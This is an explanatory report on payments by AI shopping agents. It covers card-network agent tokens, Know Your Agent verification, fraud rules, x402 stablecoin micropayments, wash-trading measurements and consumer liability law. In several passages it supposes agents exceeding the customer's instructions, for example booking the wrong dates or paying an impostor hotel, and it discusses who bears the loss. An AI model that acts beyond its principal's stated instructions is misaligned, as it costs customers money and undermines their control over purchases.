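The web signature goes to the merchant, and the issuer doesn't need to see it. Visa checks the agent's signature separately when the agent collects its payment credentials. The issuer learns about the agent from the token. In Cloudflare's example of a Visa payment, the merchant passes its processor a token number, a one-time security code and a number identifying the company that requested the token.

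That company may be an "agent enabler" rather than the agent's developer. Visa allows an enabler to connect many developers' agents through its own account, and those developers don't have their own requestor numbers. The enabler has to send identifiers for the relationship with every request to Visa. If the issuer saw only the requestor number, it could identify the enabler but might not be able to tell a properly working travel agent from a faulty one using the same service.

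Mastercard's approach gives the issuer a similar signal, an agentic token that the issuer can recognize and use to apply different risk rules to the charge. The issuer can't learn from either network's token which hotel dates the customer wanted. Mastercard's framework does have separate data fields for the basket, spending limits and expiry, which merchants can receive if they build a closer connection to agents.

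A recognized agent can also make it harder for the issuer to check with the customer. The agent usually can't complete a 3-D Secure check that requires a code or another response during checkout. Mastercard advises merchants to skip the standard challenge for agents they have verified and not to treat a failed challenge as a sign of fraud. A newer version of 3-D Secure lets the issuer send a notification to the customer's banking app instead. The customer could then approve the hotel charge in the app, if the bank supports this and the customer sees the notification in time.

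The issuer can still decline a verified agent's payment because the account is empty or because its fraud system objects.

### Agents that nobody has registered

Open-source agents that people run on their own computers, such as OpenClaw, have no credentials from the card networks. Mastercard advises merchants not to block them for that reason alone, and to use the normal checks for online card payments, such as the security code and billing address. It suggests three levels of trust. An agent with a valid signature gets full access, a recognizable agent without one gets access with monitoring, and other automated visitors are subject to the usual bot rules.

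Merchants cannot reliably tell a thief's script from an honest customer's home-built agent when neither is registered. Registration reduces the uncertainty by identifying the large commercial agents, but a merchant who blocks all unregistered agents loses some real customers.

Banks face a similar choice between allowing agents' payments by default and blocking payments from agents they haven't approved. Either policy works only on transactions that the bank recognizes as an agent's. Even if a bank blocks unapproved agents, one may still get a payment through by entering an ordinary card number, if the charge looks like the cardholder's.

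### Know Your Agent across networks

An agent that wants to use several payment systems currently has to satisfy each of them. On 10 September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, which connects digital wallets through its Alipay+ service, announced that they would work on a common approach to Know Your Agent checks. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) lists three parts:

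- **Who is responsible.** Each agent is linked to a verified operator, cardholder or organization.
- **Certification.** Each agent has to meet common requirements for security and behavior.
- **Monitoring.** Companies continue to assess the agent using information about its identity and transactions.

If this works, a developer that has proved its identity to Visa might not have to do so again for Mastercard and Ant. A wallet in Asia could recognize an agent that first registered with a card network. This could matter more to a small developer than to OpenAI or Google, which can more easily complete several programs.

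Each company keeps its own verification process and decides whether to accept a payment. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) also reports this arrangement. Mastercard might accept Visa's evidence about who runs an agent but still limit the agent's spending or refuse to register it. An issuer could also decline the $200 hotel charge even if all three companies recognized the agent.

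If the companies decide separately, one may be able to stop a malicious agent that another has wrongly certified. But they would need to tell each other about problems as well as approvals. If Visa suspended an agent at noon after a series of false bookings and Mastercard didn't find out until the next day, the agent could keep buying with Mastercard tokens all afternoon. The companies have announced monitoring as a common element but have not set a deadline for such warnings.

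They plan to begin in Singapore, through an industry platform that the country's central bank convened. Their announcement came about three weeks after Rain's alliance launched and doesn't mention that alliance, although Visa and Mastercard belong to both efforts.

### Rain looks at the model and the customer

Rain runs its own version of Know Your Agent when a partner wants to let agents make purchases. According to Carr, the review begins with how the underlying AI model tends to behave and where it fails, because agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may act differently. The partner also has to explain what the agents will do, how many cards they need, how much they normally spend and where the activity should occur.

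Rain turns this into a profile of expected behavior. For a travel agent, the profile might include one card per trip, charges of $50 to $500, and purchases from hotels and railways. Six orders for gift cards in one evening would stand out, even if each were below $300. Rain would expect the agent to check out quickly, so a fast checkout wouldn't stand out.

A profile can go out of date when the partner changes the model. In the experiments on signed instructions, one Google model accepted false claims from merchants roughly three times as often as its predecessor. If a partner switched between these models, Rain would have reason to repeat its review, even if the app and its customers stayed the same.

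Rain treats each agent as an extension of an identified person or business, not as an independent customer, so there is always someone to contact about unusual activity. The networks' proposed framework is looser because it also accepts a link to the agent's operator. Knowing the operator helps to stop a faulty agent, but Rain also needs to contact the customer to check whether someone really asked for a purchase, such as a hotel room.

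### Warning signs that stop working

Visa's *From bot to buyer* acknowledges that agents set off many of the alarms in older fraud systems. Agents also hide useful information from the merchant, who in an ordinary purchase can observe the customer's device and behavior on the website. Sardine's *Rethinking Fraud Prevention for Agentic Commerce* explains that when an agent makes the purchase, signals about the customer go to the agent's app, while the merchant sees the agent. Sardine sells fraud-detection software and is a founding member of Rain's alliance.

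Some of the missing evidence has a possible replacement:

| Usual warning sign | Why an honest agent triggers it | What to check instead |
|---|---|---|
| An internet address far from the customer | The agent runs on a company's servers | Whether a registered agent signed the request |
| Several purchases within seconds | Software can fill in forms quickly | Whether the pace and amounts fit this agent's profile |
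| An unfamiliar device | The merchant sees the agent's computer | Whether the customer approved the purchase on a known phone |
| No natural typing or mouse movement | Nobody is using the keyboard | How the customer behaved when linking the card or setting the limit |
| A failed 3-D Secure challenge | The agent can't answer it | Whether the customer approved the charge in the banking app |

The replacements can also miss fraud. A thief who takes over a customer's account with an agent platform gets a genuine agent with a valid signature, which would pass all the hotel's checks. The agent platform is more likely to notice, for example if someone logs in from a new phone, adds a new delivery address and immediately asks for expensive electronics.

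This helps explain Visa's purchase of BioCatch, which analyzes how people type, swipe and move a mouse during banking sessions, looking for signs that the person is an impostor or is following a fraudster's instructions. The analysis could help when a person logs in to a bank, links a card to an agent or raises the $300 limit, but it won't identify the customer at a hotel checkout that an agent completes alone. Banks could also use it to notice that software has taken control of a session a person began. They would still have to find out whether the customer had authorized the software.

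Many banks expect the problem to grow. Mastercard cites a survey in which 78% of financial institutions said agentic commerce would increase fraud significantly.

### How many false alarms are worth it

A fraud rule can block an honest purchase or miss a fraudulent one. Suppose agents attempt 100,000 purchases, of which 500 (0.5%) are fraudulent. These numbers and the rates below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the trade-off between the two errors.

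An old rule blocks purchases that are very fast or come from a distant server. It catches 90% of the fraud but also blocks 20% of honest purchases, because many legitimate agents buy this way too. A newer rule, based on the agent's registration and usual behavior, catches 80% of the fraud and blocks 1% of honest purchases.

| | No rule | Old rule | Newer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent purchases stopped | 0 | 450 | 400 |
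| Fraudulent purchases missed | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest purchases blocked | 0 | 19,900 | 995 |
| Share of blocked purchases that were fraudulent | – | 2.2% | 28.7% |

The old rule stops more fraud, but about 98% of the purchases it blocks are legitimate. Fraud is so rare in this example that even a modest error rate on legitimate purchases produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

Now suppose that each missed fraud costs $100 and each blocked honest purchase costs $10 in lost business. The total cost is:

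**cost = missed frauds × $100 + blocked honest purchases × $10**

That comes to $50,000 for letting every purchase through. The old rule costs $204,000, about four times as much, and the newer one costs $19,950.

The old rule misses 50 fewer frauds but blocks 18,905 more honest purchases, which costs an extra $189,050. It is the better choice only if the average missed fraud costs more than about $3,800. A bank would be unlikely to lose that much on a card with a $300 total limit, but it could if the agent had access to a business's main account. The strictness of a fraud rule should therefore depend partly on how much the agent can spend.

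A bank could also ask customers about the 1,395 purchases that the newer rule flags, instead of simply approving or blocking them. Asking about all 20,350 flagged by the old rule would annoy far more people, and customers who receive frequent false alarms may start approving purchases without looking.

### A registered agent at the impostor's hotel

These checks may not stop a genuine agent from paying the wrong hotel. Suppose the agent follows a link to a website that copies the hotel's name, photos and prices but has one letter changed in its web address. The agent signs its request for that address. The impostor can verify the signature as easily as the real hotel could, and so learn that a trusted agent with a customer's money has arrived.

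The impostor can't forward the signed request to the real hotel, because the signature is valid only for the false address. It doesn't need to, because the agent requests a $250 token and the network issues it to a registered agent acting for a real customer. As with a Rain card, restricting the token to one merchant doesn't help if the agent has named the impostor as that merchant. The issuer sees a plausible travel purchase from an agent with a good record, and may be less suspicious than it would be of an unknown bot.

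Rain's profile wouldn't flag the payment either, since $250 for a hotel is normal spending for a travel agent. Monitoring might catch the impostor, but only after the first customers have paid, when several complain or many agents suddenly start paying a hotel that opened its merchant account last week.

This case lacks a check on the merchant. In its guide, Mastercard describes a nearly identical case, in which a fraudster copies an office-supplies retailer, and warns that an agent may miss signs that would alert a person. Mastercard, Visa and American Express are developing ways for merchants to register and prove their identity to agents before payment. The real hotel could then sign its checkout page with a registered key, which the impostor wouldn't have.

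Merchant validation is still optional and under development, and it would have to confirm more than that a business is registered. A fraudster could register a travel company with a similar name and truthfully prove that it owned the false website. The agent would have to compare the verified name and address with those of the hotel the customer meant. If the customer had asked only for "a hotel near the station", there would be no name to compare. While many independent hotels remain unregistered, an agent that refuses to pay unverified merchants will also reject some genuine hotels.

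## Stablecoin payments without a card

Before an agent books the $300 trip, it may buy information, such as current room prices or a forecast of train delays. Some companies sell such data per request for as little as a tenth of a cent. Card fees make such small sales unprofitable, which is one reason about half of the alliance's founders build on blockchains.

### What a card fee does to a small payment

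Merchants usually pay a percentage of each card sale plus a fixed fee. AWS's *Technical deep dive* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives $0.30 as an example of the fixed part. Coinbase, a crypto exchange that also processes stablecoin payments for sellers, charges $0.001 per payment after the first 1,000 each month. As a share of the price, the two fees look like this:

| Purchase | Fixed card fee ($0.30) | Coinbase's fee ($0.001) |
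|---|---|---|
| $200 hotel room | 0.15% | 0.0005% |
| $1 report | 30% | 0.1% |
| $0.01 web page | 3,000% | 10% |
| $0.001 data request | 30,000% | 100% |

The fixed card fee barely matters for the room, but it is 300 times the price of the data request. Even Coinbase's fee would equal the full price of that request. Sellers can lower the fee per request by grouping payments. Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* describes a method in which the buyer makes a deposit and signs a small voucher for each request, and the seller later claims thousands of vouchers in one blockchain transaction. For 1,000 requests at $0.001, the deposit and the claim would together cost $0.002, or 0.2% of the $1 in sales. The method is still immature, and Coinbase withdrew it from its standard software for sellers because the software could have accepted a buyer's payment without paying the seller.

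Paying for the room by card has other advantages. The hotel already accepts cards and can place a hold for extras, and the customer can dispute the charge. Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* summarizes research that Visa funded and carried out with the data company Artemis. It predicts that cards will handle consumer-sized purchases and stablecoins will handle tiny payments between programs. Visa has an interest in that conclusion, although the fees support it.

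Several founders would profit directly from the tiny payments. Circle issues USDC, the dollar stablecoin that made up 99.6% of the value in a large set of such payments that Hodge (2026) analyzed in *Who's Actually Paying?* for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs. Coinbase can settle the payments on the blockchains of two other founders, Solana and Monad. Rain also expects software to buy from software. In *Machine-initiated payments will unlock new opportunities for payment credentials*, Shah argues that cards were not designed for such purchases and that a new kind of credential should contain the customer's limits and a way to revoke them.

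### How x402 works

x402 is an open protocol for paying as part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase developed it and launched it in May 2025, and an independent foundation now maintains it. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's engineers set aside in 1997 and that websites hardly ever used.

*x402 Specification v2* defines the messages, and Coinbase's *How x402 works* gives the order of events:

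1. The agent asks a server for some data.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and states its price, the currency and blockchain it accepts, the wallet address to pay and a time limit. The specification's sample price is one cent in USDC, payable within 60 seconds.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization with the payer, recipient, amount, start and expiry times, and a random number that works only once. The agent repeats its request with this attached.
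4. The server asks a facilitator, a company that handles the blockchain for it, to verify the payment. The facilitator checks the signature, the wallet's balance, the amount, the times and the match with the server's terms. It then simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed.
5. The server prepares the data but doesn't send it yet.
6. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain, and the money moves from the agent's wallet to the seller's.
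7. The server sends the data, along with a reference to the transaction.

Cloudflare points out that the facilitator never holds the money. It also can't change the recipient or raise the amount, because the agent's wallet has signed both. But the agent pays before it sees the data, so a dishonest seller can keep the cent and send nothing useful.

An agent can also pay twice by mistake. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old authorization, but if settlement is slow and the agent signs a new one, both payments may go through. Coinbase tells developers to check what happened to the first payment before making another.

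x402 handles one payment at a time and leaves the customer's budget to other software. A server that asks for $340 gets it if the agent's wallet signs.

### Amazon's limit on the wallet

AgentCore Payments, an Amazon service for developers, adds a budget to x402. It left preview on 18 August 2026, the day Rain announced the alliance, according to AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026).

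Customers use a debit card or stablecoins to fund a wallet provided by Coinbase or Stripe's subsidiary Privy, and must authorize the agent to use it, according to AWS's *Agents that transact*. The developer then opens a payment session with an expiry time and, optionally, a spending limit. The examples in AWS's *Create a payment session* allow $100 over one or two hours.

When a server replies with a 402, AgentCore compares the price with what remains of the session's budget. It has the wallet sign the payment if the budget is sufficient and otherwise refuses, so the seller never receives a signature it could use to collect the money. The AI model can't sign the payment itself because it has no direct access to the wallet's keys, according to CloudThat, a cloud-training company. CloudThat also reports that AgentCore reserves the amount before each payment, which should stop two simultaneous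 purchases from using the same dollars. If the signing fails, the amount goes back into the budget.

The limit therefore exists only in Amazon's system. The seller, the facilitator and the blockchain have no record of it, and it doesn't cover an agent's other wallets. It also resets with each new session, so the developer has to keep the agent from opening sessions freely.

AWS's *SessionLimits* lists only one setting, the maximum amount, with none for merchants, items or dates. Coinbase's software for buyers lets a developer cap each payment as well as the total, and restrict which addresses the agent may pay.

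### Agent Pay for Machines

Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June for frequent, very small payments. More than 30 companies are participating in it or supporting it, including Coinbase, Stripe and at least six of the alliance's other founders: Rain, Basis Theory, Coinflow, Crossmint, PayOS and Turnkey.

Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* explains the service using the example of a coffee shop that wants a website. The shop's agent finds suppliers for photographs, text, a web address and hosting, and proposes a budget. The owner approves a spending limit and chooses how to fund it, for instance with a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit facility. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, records the approval. The agent then pays suppliers with signed vouchers that stay off the blockchain. Each supplier collects its vouchers, submits them together and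 receives ordinary money or stablecoins.

This lets the shop pay by card while the photographer receives stablecoins, or the other way round. Grouping purchases also solves the problem of fixed fees on small payments. If the agent buys 10,000 image edits at $0.001 each, the supplier makes one claim for $10, and a fixed fee of $0.30 would take 3% of it. Mastercard's launch material doesn't list its actual fees.

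Mastercard guarantees settlement, so suppliers can accept a voucher without worrying that the money will be gone before they claim it. In Coinbase's method, the buyer's deposit provides that security. Mastercard hasn't explained how it keeps the running total. A supplier can check that a voucher is genuine, but the smart contract can't count vouchers that nobody has submitted. Two suppliers could therefore accept vouchers that together exceed the limit, much as two card issuers could on the $300 trip. Unless some other system stops the second voucher, someone has to cover the excess.

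### What changes without a card

An x402 payment is final once it settles, so there are no chargebacks. Coinbase aims to settle 95% of payments within 0.9 seconds on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic. Sellers benefit because a buyer can't receive the goods and then reverse the payment, but buyers have to be much more careful about whom they pay.

A refund is a new transfer, which the seller has to choose to send. An optional addition to x402 lets sellers sign their offers and receipts, so a buyer could prove what a seller had promised. The buyer would still need someone with the power to make the seller pay.

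x402 also does without the identity check behind a card. The seller sees a wallet address, and the protocol doesn't require a name. The company that supplied the wallet may have identified its customer, but it doesn't have to tell the seller. According to Hodge, people can declare in public registries that they own an agent's address, but most don't, and nobody verifies the claims.

Sanctions screening depends on the facilitator. Coinbase checks the payer's and recipient's addresses against US sanctions lists and for other signs of risk, and declines suspicious payments before any money moves. But anyone can run a facilitator, so a seller who wants to avoid these checks could look for one that doesn't make them, or process the blockchain payments without one. Card payments have to go through banks, which must screen their own customers.

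x402 payments are less private than card payments in one important respect. Anyone can look up an x402 payment's amount, time, sender and recipient, while a card payment is visible to the companies that handle it. The x402 record contains no names, but someone who learns which wallet belongs to the customer can see every payment it has made, including one to a hotel. Using a new wallet for each trip helps only a little, because the transfer that funds it can also be traced. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) linked whole groups of wallets by tracing who had first funded them.

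### The $300 trip without a card

Amazon built AgentCore Payments for data and online content, not for travel. But suppose that the hotel and the railway accept x402, and that the agent's session has a $300 limit:

| Failure | What AgentCore does | What the customer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| One charge of $340 | Refuses to sign | Nothing |
| $200 room, then $150 tickets | Signs the first payment and refuses the second | Up to $200, if the room is no use without the tickets |
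| $200 room for the wrong dates | Signs | Up to $200, depending on the hotel |
| $250 to an impostor | Signs | $250, almost certainly for good |

The second result holds only if both purchases happen in one session. If the session expires after the agent books the room, the developer has to set the next session's limit to $100, not $300.

The customer can ask the hotel to correct the dates or refund the room, as with a card payment. A real hotel has a reputation to protect and may agree. If it refuses, the customer has no card issuer to take up the dispute.

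An impostor won't agree to a refund. x402 ensures that the money reaches the address in the server's reply, but the impostor wrote that reply. Sanctions screening would catch the payment only if the address already looked suspicious. Coinbase's list of permitted addresses, like the merchant list on a Rain card, would block the payment unless the impostor's address was on the list. Circle can freeze USDC at an address, which might save some of the money if someone acts before the thief moves it.

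Being unable to reverse a payment does little harm when a single bad purchase costs a tenth of a cent, since nobody would bother to dispute it. Repeated payments are a greater danger, because an agent stuck in a loop could spend the whole $300 on 300,000 useless data requests. The session limit would end the loop, but the customer would have to ask the seller for a refund.

### How much money moves through x402

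x402 payments are public, but it is hard to tell which of them are real purchases. The web request leaves no mark on the blockchain, so an x402 payment looks like any other authorized transfer of USDC, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains. Ling and colleagues therefore counted only transfers that came through 30 known facilitators. On Base, they found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026.

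Many of these were artificial. The usual signs of fake trading are little help in finding them, because honest agents also pay around the clock, in identical small amounts, from wallets that one company may have funded. The team instead traced whether the money ever reached anyone else:

- $23.9 million (54%) came from wallets paying themselves or from closed loops in which all the money stayed within one group.
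- $7.4 million (17%) moved between wallets with a suspicious link, such as a common source of funds. Some of this could be a platform's internal bookkeeping for real customers.
- $12.8 million (29%) went to recipients with no visible link to the payer.

Real trade could be as high as $20.3 million, the sum of the last two groups. But only $187,861 demonstrably went from an apparently unconnected payer to a service in Coinbase's public catalog, which AgentCore also offers to agents. The catalog's 25,163 listings for Base led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

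One operator in the second group, lnpay, used its 337 wallets to make 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the original funder. The net cost was only $6,917. Facilitators paid the blockchain fees, and x402 services with more transactions place higher in public rankings. Ling and colleagues make no claim about any operator's motives. They found that the largest lasting fall in daily payments, about 684,000, came when the biggest facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, although some of the fleets were also shutting down around then.

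Activity in 2026 has been much lower than in late 2025. From January to 23 June, Base carried 25.3 million x402 payments of all kinds, or about 145,500 a day. In November 2025 alone there were 64.3 million. Monthly value also fell, from $5.15 million in November to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to Artemis data in CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

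Visa and Artemis put total x402 payments from May 2025 to 21 April 2026 at $15.0 million, after removing test and artificial payments. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* attributes about 90% of that later total to roughly 4,000 wallets. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* says Artemis keeps its filtering rules secret to make them harder to evade, so outsiders can't check them. Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but $15.0 million divided by its count of 109.6 million transactions is about 14 cents.

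Hodge covered three blockchains and a longer period, from May 2025 to about September 2026. He started with $52.7 million in payments and removed those that wallets made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million.

He then estimated how much of this came from AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. His looser test counted payers as agents if their payments varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. The stricter one also required activity over several months and either a public registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. These estimates may be too low, since an agent that repeatedly buys the same data at a fixed price would count as a script.

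Hodge estimates that agents spent about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026. That is far below the millions of dollars a month that Rain's chief executive reported for agents using Rain, though nobody has screened Rain's figure in the same way.

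## Who bears the loss when an agent buys wrongly

Spending limits rarely stop an agent from booking a room for the wrong dates or paying an impostor. When that happens, the customer or one of the companies involved bears the loss. No law in force in the United States, the EU or the UK deals specifically with purchases by AI agents, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) by Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks. Who pays therefore depends on ordinary payment law, and often on whether the customer "authorized" the payment.

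### What counts as unauthorized

US law protects customers well against thieves. A customer who promptly reports a stolen card typically loses no more than $50 on a credit card or $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorized.

An agent's mistake fits these rules poorly because the customer gave the agent access. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, prepaid accounts and electronic bank transfers, defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone else starts "without actual authority" and that brings the consumer no benefit (eCFR). It excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official comments from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2016), the consumer therefore bears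 the whole loss when a relative or colleague who has permission to use the card goes beyond it. For example, if a customer lends a sister a debit card for groceries and she buys a television, the bank owes nothing.

It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a person, but the customer may lose either way. If the company running the agent is the "person", the customer gave it access, and if the agent is only a tool, the customer made the payment. The customer's better argument is that they never handed over a card or code, because the card network gave the agent a token. The bank would reply that the customer approved the token.

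Lawyers disagree about who will bear the loss. Goodwin considers the question between customers and banks largely settled in the banks' favor. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on the question in November 2026.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, has a broader test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) treats a charge as unauthorized only if the person who made it lacked "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the customer's conduct gives others good reason to think the agent may act. A hotel that receives a valid token from a registered agent has such a reason, even if the agent has misunderstood the dates.

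Customers keep their protection if a thief takes over the agent. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat transfers as unauthorized when someone makes them with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained by fraud.

### A US credit card

Under Regulation Z, credit card customers can also dispute a charge, even one they authorized, if they or their "designee" did not accept the goods or services, or if the merchant did not deliver them as agreed.

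This covers the case of the impostor, because the customer paid $250 for a room that doesn't exist. After the chargeback, the impostor's acquirer has to recover the money from the impostor. If the impostor's account is empty, the acquirer bears the loss, so it has good reason to check new merchants carefully.

The customer has a weaker case when the agent books a room for the wrong dates. Suppose the customer wanted 12 to 14 March and the agent booked 19 to 21 March. The hotel is ready to provide what it sold, and it can argue that the agent accepted the booking as the customer's designee. The customer will probably pay unless the hotel allows a free cancellation or doesn't contest the dispute. Goodwin expects some customers to present simple regret as a failure of delivery.

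The customer must also notify the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. Someone who books in January for a stay in June may discover the impostor only on arrival, months after the deadline.

### A US debit or prepaid card

Regulation E's list of errors includes unauthorized transfers, wrong amounts and the bank's bookkeeping mistakes. It doesn't include a merchant's failure to deliver, so it doesn't cover the wrong dates or, in most cases, the impostor. If the impostor kept the card details and made a second, unapproved charge, the customer could recover that one. The original $250 is harder to recover because the agent meant to pay it.

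Debit card customers can still use the card networks' chargeback rules, which also cover services that are never provided. In the impostor case, the result is therefore often the same as with a credit card, but the customer's claim rests on private rules between companies instead of a federal right.

Rain describes its stablecoin-backed card as a credit card, which suggests that Regulation Z applies, but the legal classification depends on how the account works.

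### An EU card

The EU's Second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank has to prove this, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. If the payment was unauthorized, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they committed fraud or were grossly negligent.

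Visa's European agent program gives banks some evidence of consent by using a passkey to link each payment to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. The instruction may still not cover the payment. For remote payments, PSD2 generally requires the customer's approval to be tied to a specific amount and payee, but not to what the customer is buying. A payment of the right amount to the right hotel is therefore probably authorized even if the agent booked the wrong dates. The customer has a better claim if they approved the real hotel by name and the money went to an impostor. That claim fails if the agent had put the impostor on the approval screen and the customer accepted it.

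Under EU consumer law, customers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not accommodation booked for specific dates, so the law offers little help when an agent books the wrong dates.

In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on the Payment Services Regulation, which will replace much of PSD2 after a transition period. It will require banks to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, but that rule doesn't cover a fake hotel. Online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up will also owe money to banks that have refunded the victims. This could matter if the agent found the fake hotel through an advertisement.

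### A stablecoin transfer

The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law signed in July 2025, regulates issuers' reserves and requires issuers to redeem their coins and to be able to freeze them under a lawful order. It has no procedure for a customer whose agent paid the wrong hotel. In January 2025, the CFPB proposed interpreting Regulation E to cover some stablecoin payments, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

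A freeze usually depends on a request from a court or law enforcement, and customers have no standard right to demand one, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. Since blockchain payments are final, the customer depends on the recipient's goodwill for a refund. The customer is better protected when the same stablecoins back a Rain card, because the hotel then receives a card payment that the customer can dispute.

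| Payment method | Who probably loses $200 on the wrong dates | Who probably loses $250 to the impostor |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Customer, unless the hotel refunds or loses the dispute | Impostor's acquirer, if it can't recover the money |
| US debit or prepaid card | Customer, with the same exceptions | Often the acquirer, under network rules |
| EU card | Customer, with the same exceptions | Often the acquirer, under network rules |
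| Stablecoin transfer | Customer, unless the hotel refunds | Customer |

### Visa's and Mastercard's rules in late 2026

Visa released its first rules for agentic payments on 18 April 2026, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Chargeflow summarizes the edition of 24 October. The company providing the agent must:

- get the cardholder's consent and verify their identity before storing a card or acting on instructions
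- put an expiry date on those instructions
- buy only according to criteria the cardholder has set
- keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days after the payment is processed

The same section makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. So an agent that books the wrong week might breach the rule on cardholder criteria, and the customer might still owe the $200. Visa can disqualify the agent's provider, but that doesn't refund the customer. Goodwin notes that following the network's rules doesn't protect a provider from customers' claims for breach of contract.

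Visa's rules bind issuers and acquirers, and they can't take away a customer's rights under Regulation E or Z. The responsibility clause weakens a claim that the agent acted alone, but the customer can still complain that a hotel never provided the room.

*Agentic Commerce, June 2026* (2026), by Evidora, which sells dispute tools, reports that Visa has confirmed its "zero liability" promise covers payments by agents. If so, the two policies can coexist. The promise would protect a customer if a thief took over their agent, while the clause would apply to the agent's own mistakes.

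Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention agents in mid-2026, according to FBT Gibbons. Mastercard's published principles for agentic commerce call for clear intent, secure credentials and a verifiable agent, but Chargeflow found nothing in them about liability or disputes. Neither network has a public dispute code for agents' mistakes.

### What each side has to prove

The customer's complaint therefore has to fit an existing category:

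| Complaint | Usual category | Useful evidence for the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| "I didn't make this purchase" | Visa 10.4, Mastercard 4837 | A link to the customer's earlier purchases, or a completed 3-D Secure check |
| "The room never existed" | Visa 13.1, Mastercard 4853 | A confirmation and proof that the room was available |
| "The room isn't as described" | Visa 13.3, Mastercard 4853 | The description and terms shown before payment |
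| "The agent ignored my dates" | None of its own | The customer's instruction, if the hotel has it |

For the first complaint, Visa lets merchants use a procedure called Compelling Evidence 3.0. Originally, the merchant had to find two older, undisputed payments with the same card and match at least two details to the disputed one, including either the internet address or the device. An agent weakens this evidence because it connects from its own server. The hotel may match the customer's account and street address, but not the laptop the customer used last year. Visa expanded the procedure on 24 October. RapidCents, a payment processor, expects the change to give merchants more ways to connect a disputed purchase to legitimate activity.

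Evidora warns that merchants can often prove that an agent acted, but not that a person authorized it. A signed instruction would help if the dispute system can handle it. TinyFish found no field for such an instruction in the networks' public dispute guides, and no standard for explaining why an agent chose one option over another. Visa plans to supply "commerce signals" from agents to make purchases easier to track and disputes easier to manage, according to its developer page.

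The 120-day confirmation rule is too short for travel. If an agent books a June trip in January, its provider can delete the confirmation in May, before the customer arrives. Visa generally allows a dispute over a missing service until 120 days after the customer expected to receive it. Agent providers should keep travel records at least until that deadline.

An issuer defending a refusal to refund needs different evidence, showing that the customer gave the agent access and had not withdrawn it. A record of when the customer revoked permission could therefore decide a case, particularly for debit cards.

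### The arguments over who should pay

Visa's clause makes the customer responsible for the agent's actions, since the customer chose the agent, wrote the request and benefits from the convenience. If customers could return any purchase they disliked by blaming the software, some would. Carr, Rain's compliance chief, says "the agent did it" can't become a loophole for cardholders, but he also wants room for legitimate errors that aren't fraud. That exception matters because customers can't inspect an AI model. Someone who clearly asked for 12 to 14 March had no practical way to stop the agent from booking the following week.

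Chargebacks can make an honest merchant, such as a hotel, pay for a mistake made by someone else's software, though few people openly argue that it should. The best argument for this is that a hotel can sometimes resell the room, which makes its loss smaller than the customer's. Chargebacks911's *Agentic Commerce* gives the merchant's reply, which is that the transaction worked as intended and the customer just doesn't feel responsible for it. Goodwin observes that large merchants can make agent platforms accept this risk by contract, but smaller ones often lack the bargaining power.

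**The issuer.** Congress made banks bear most losses from unauthorized electronic transfers because it considered such fraud as serious as a bank's own bookkeeping error, according to Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*. Banks can spread losses over many customers and invest in prevention. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has gone further by promising to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. Banks object that they can't see what the customer asked the agent to do. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that widespread agent errors could overwhelm the dispute system, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*.

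A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The provider sees both the request and the purchase, so it can add a check that the dates match. It could reply that many requests are vague and that asking customers to approve every detail would make the product less useful, but neither point excuses ignoring a stated date. A harder problem is that a small startup may be unable to pay if a faulty update causes thousands of wrong bookings.

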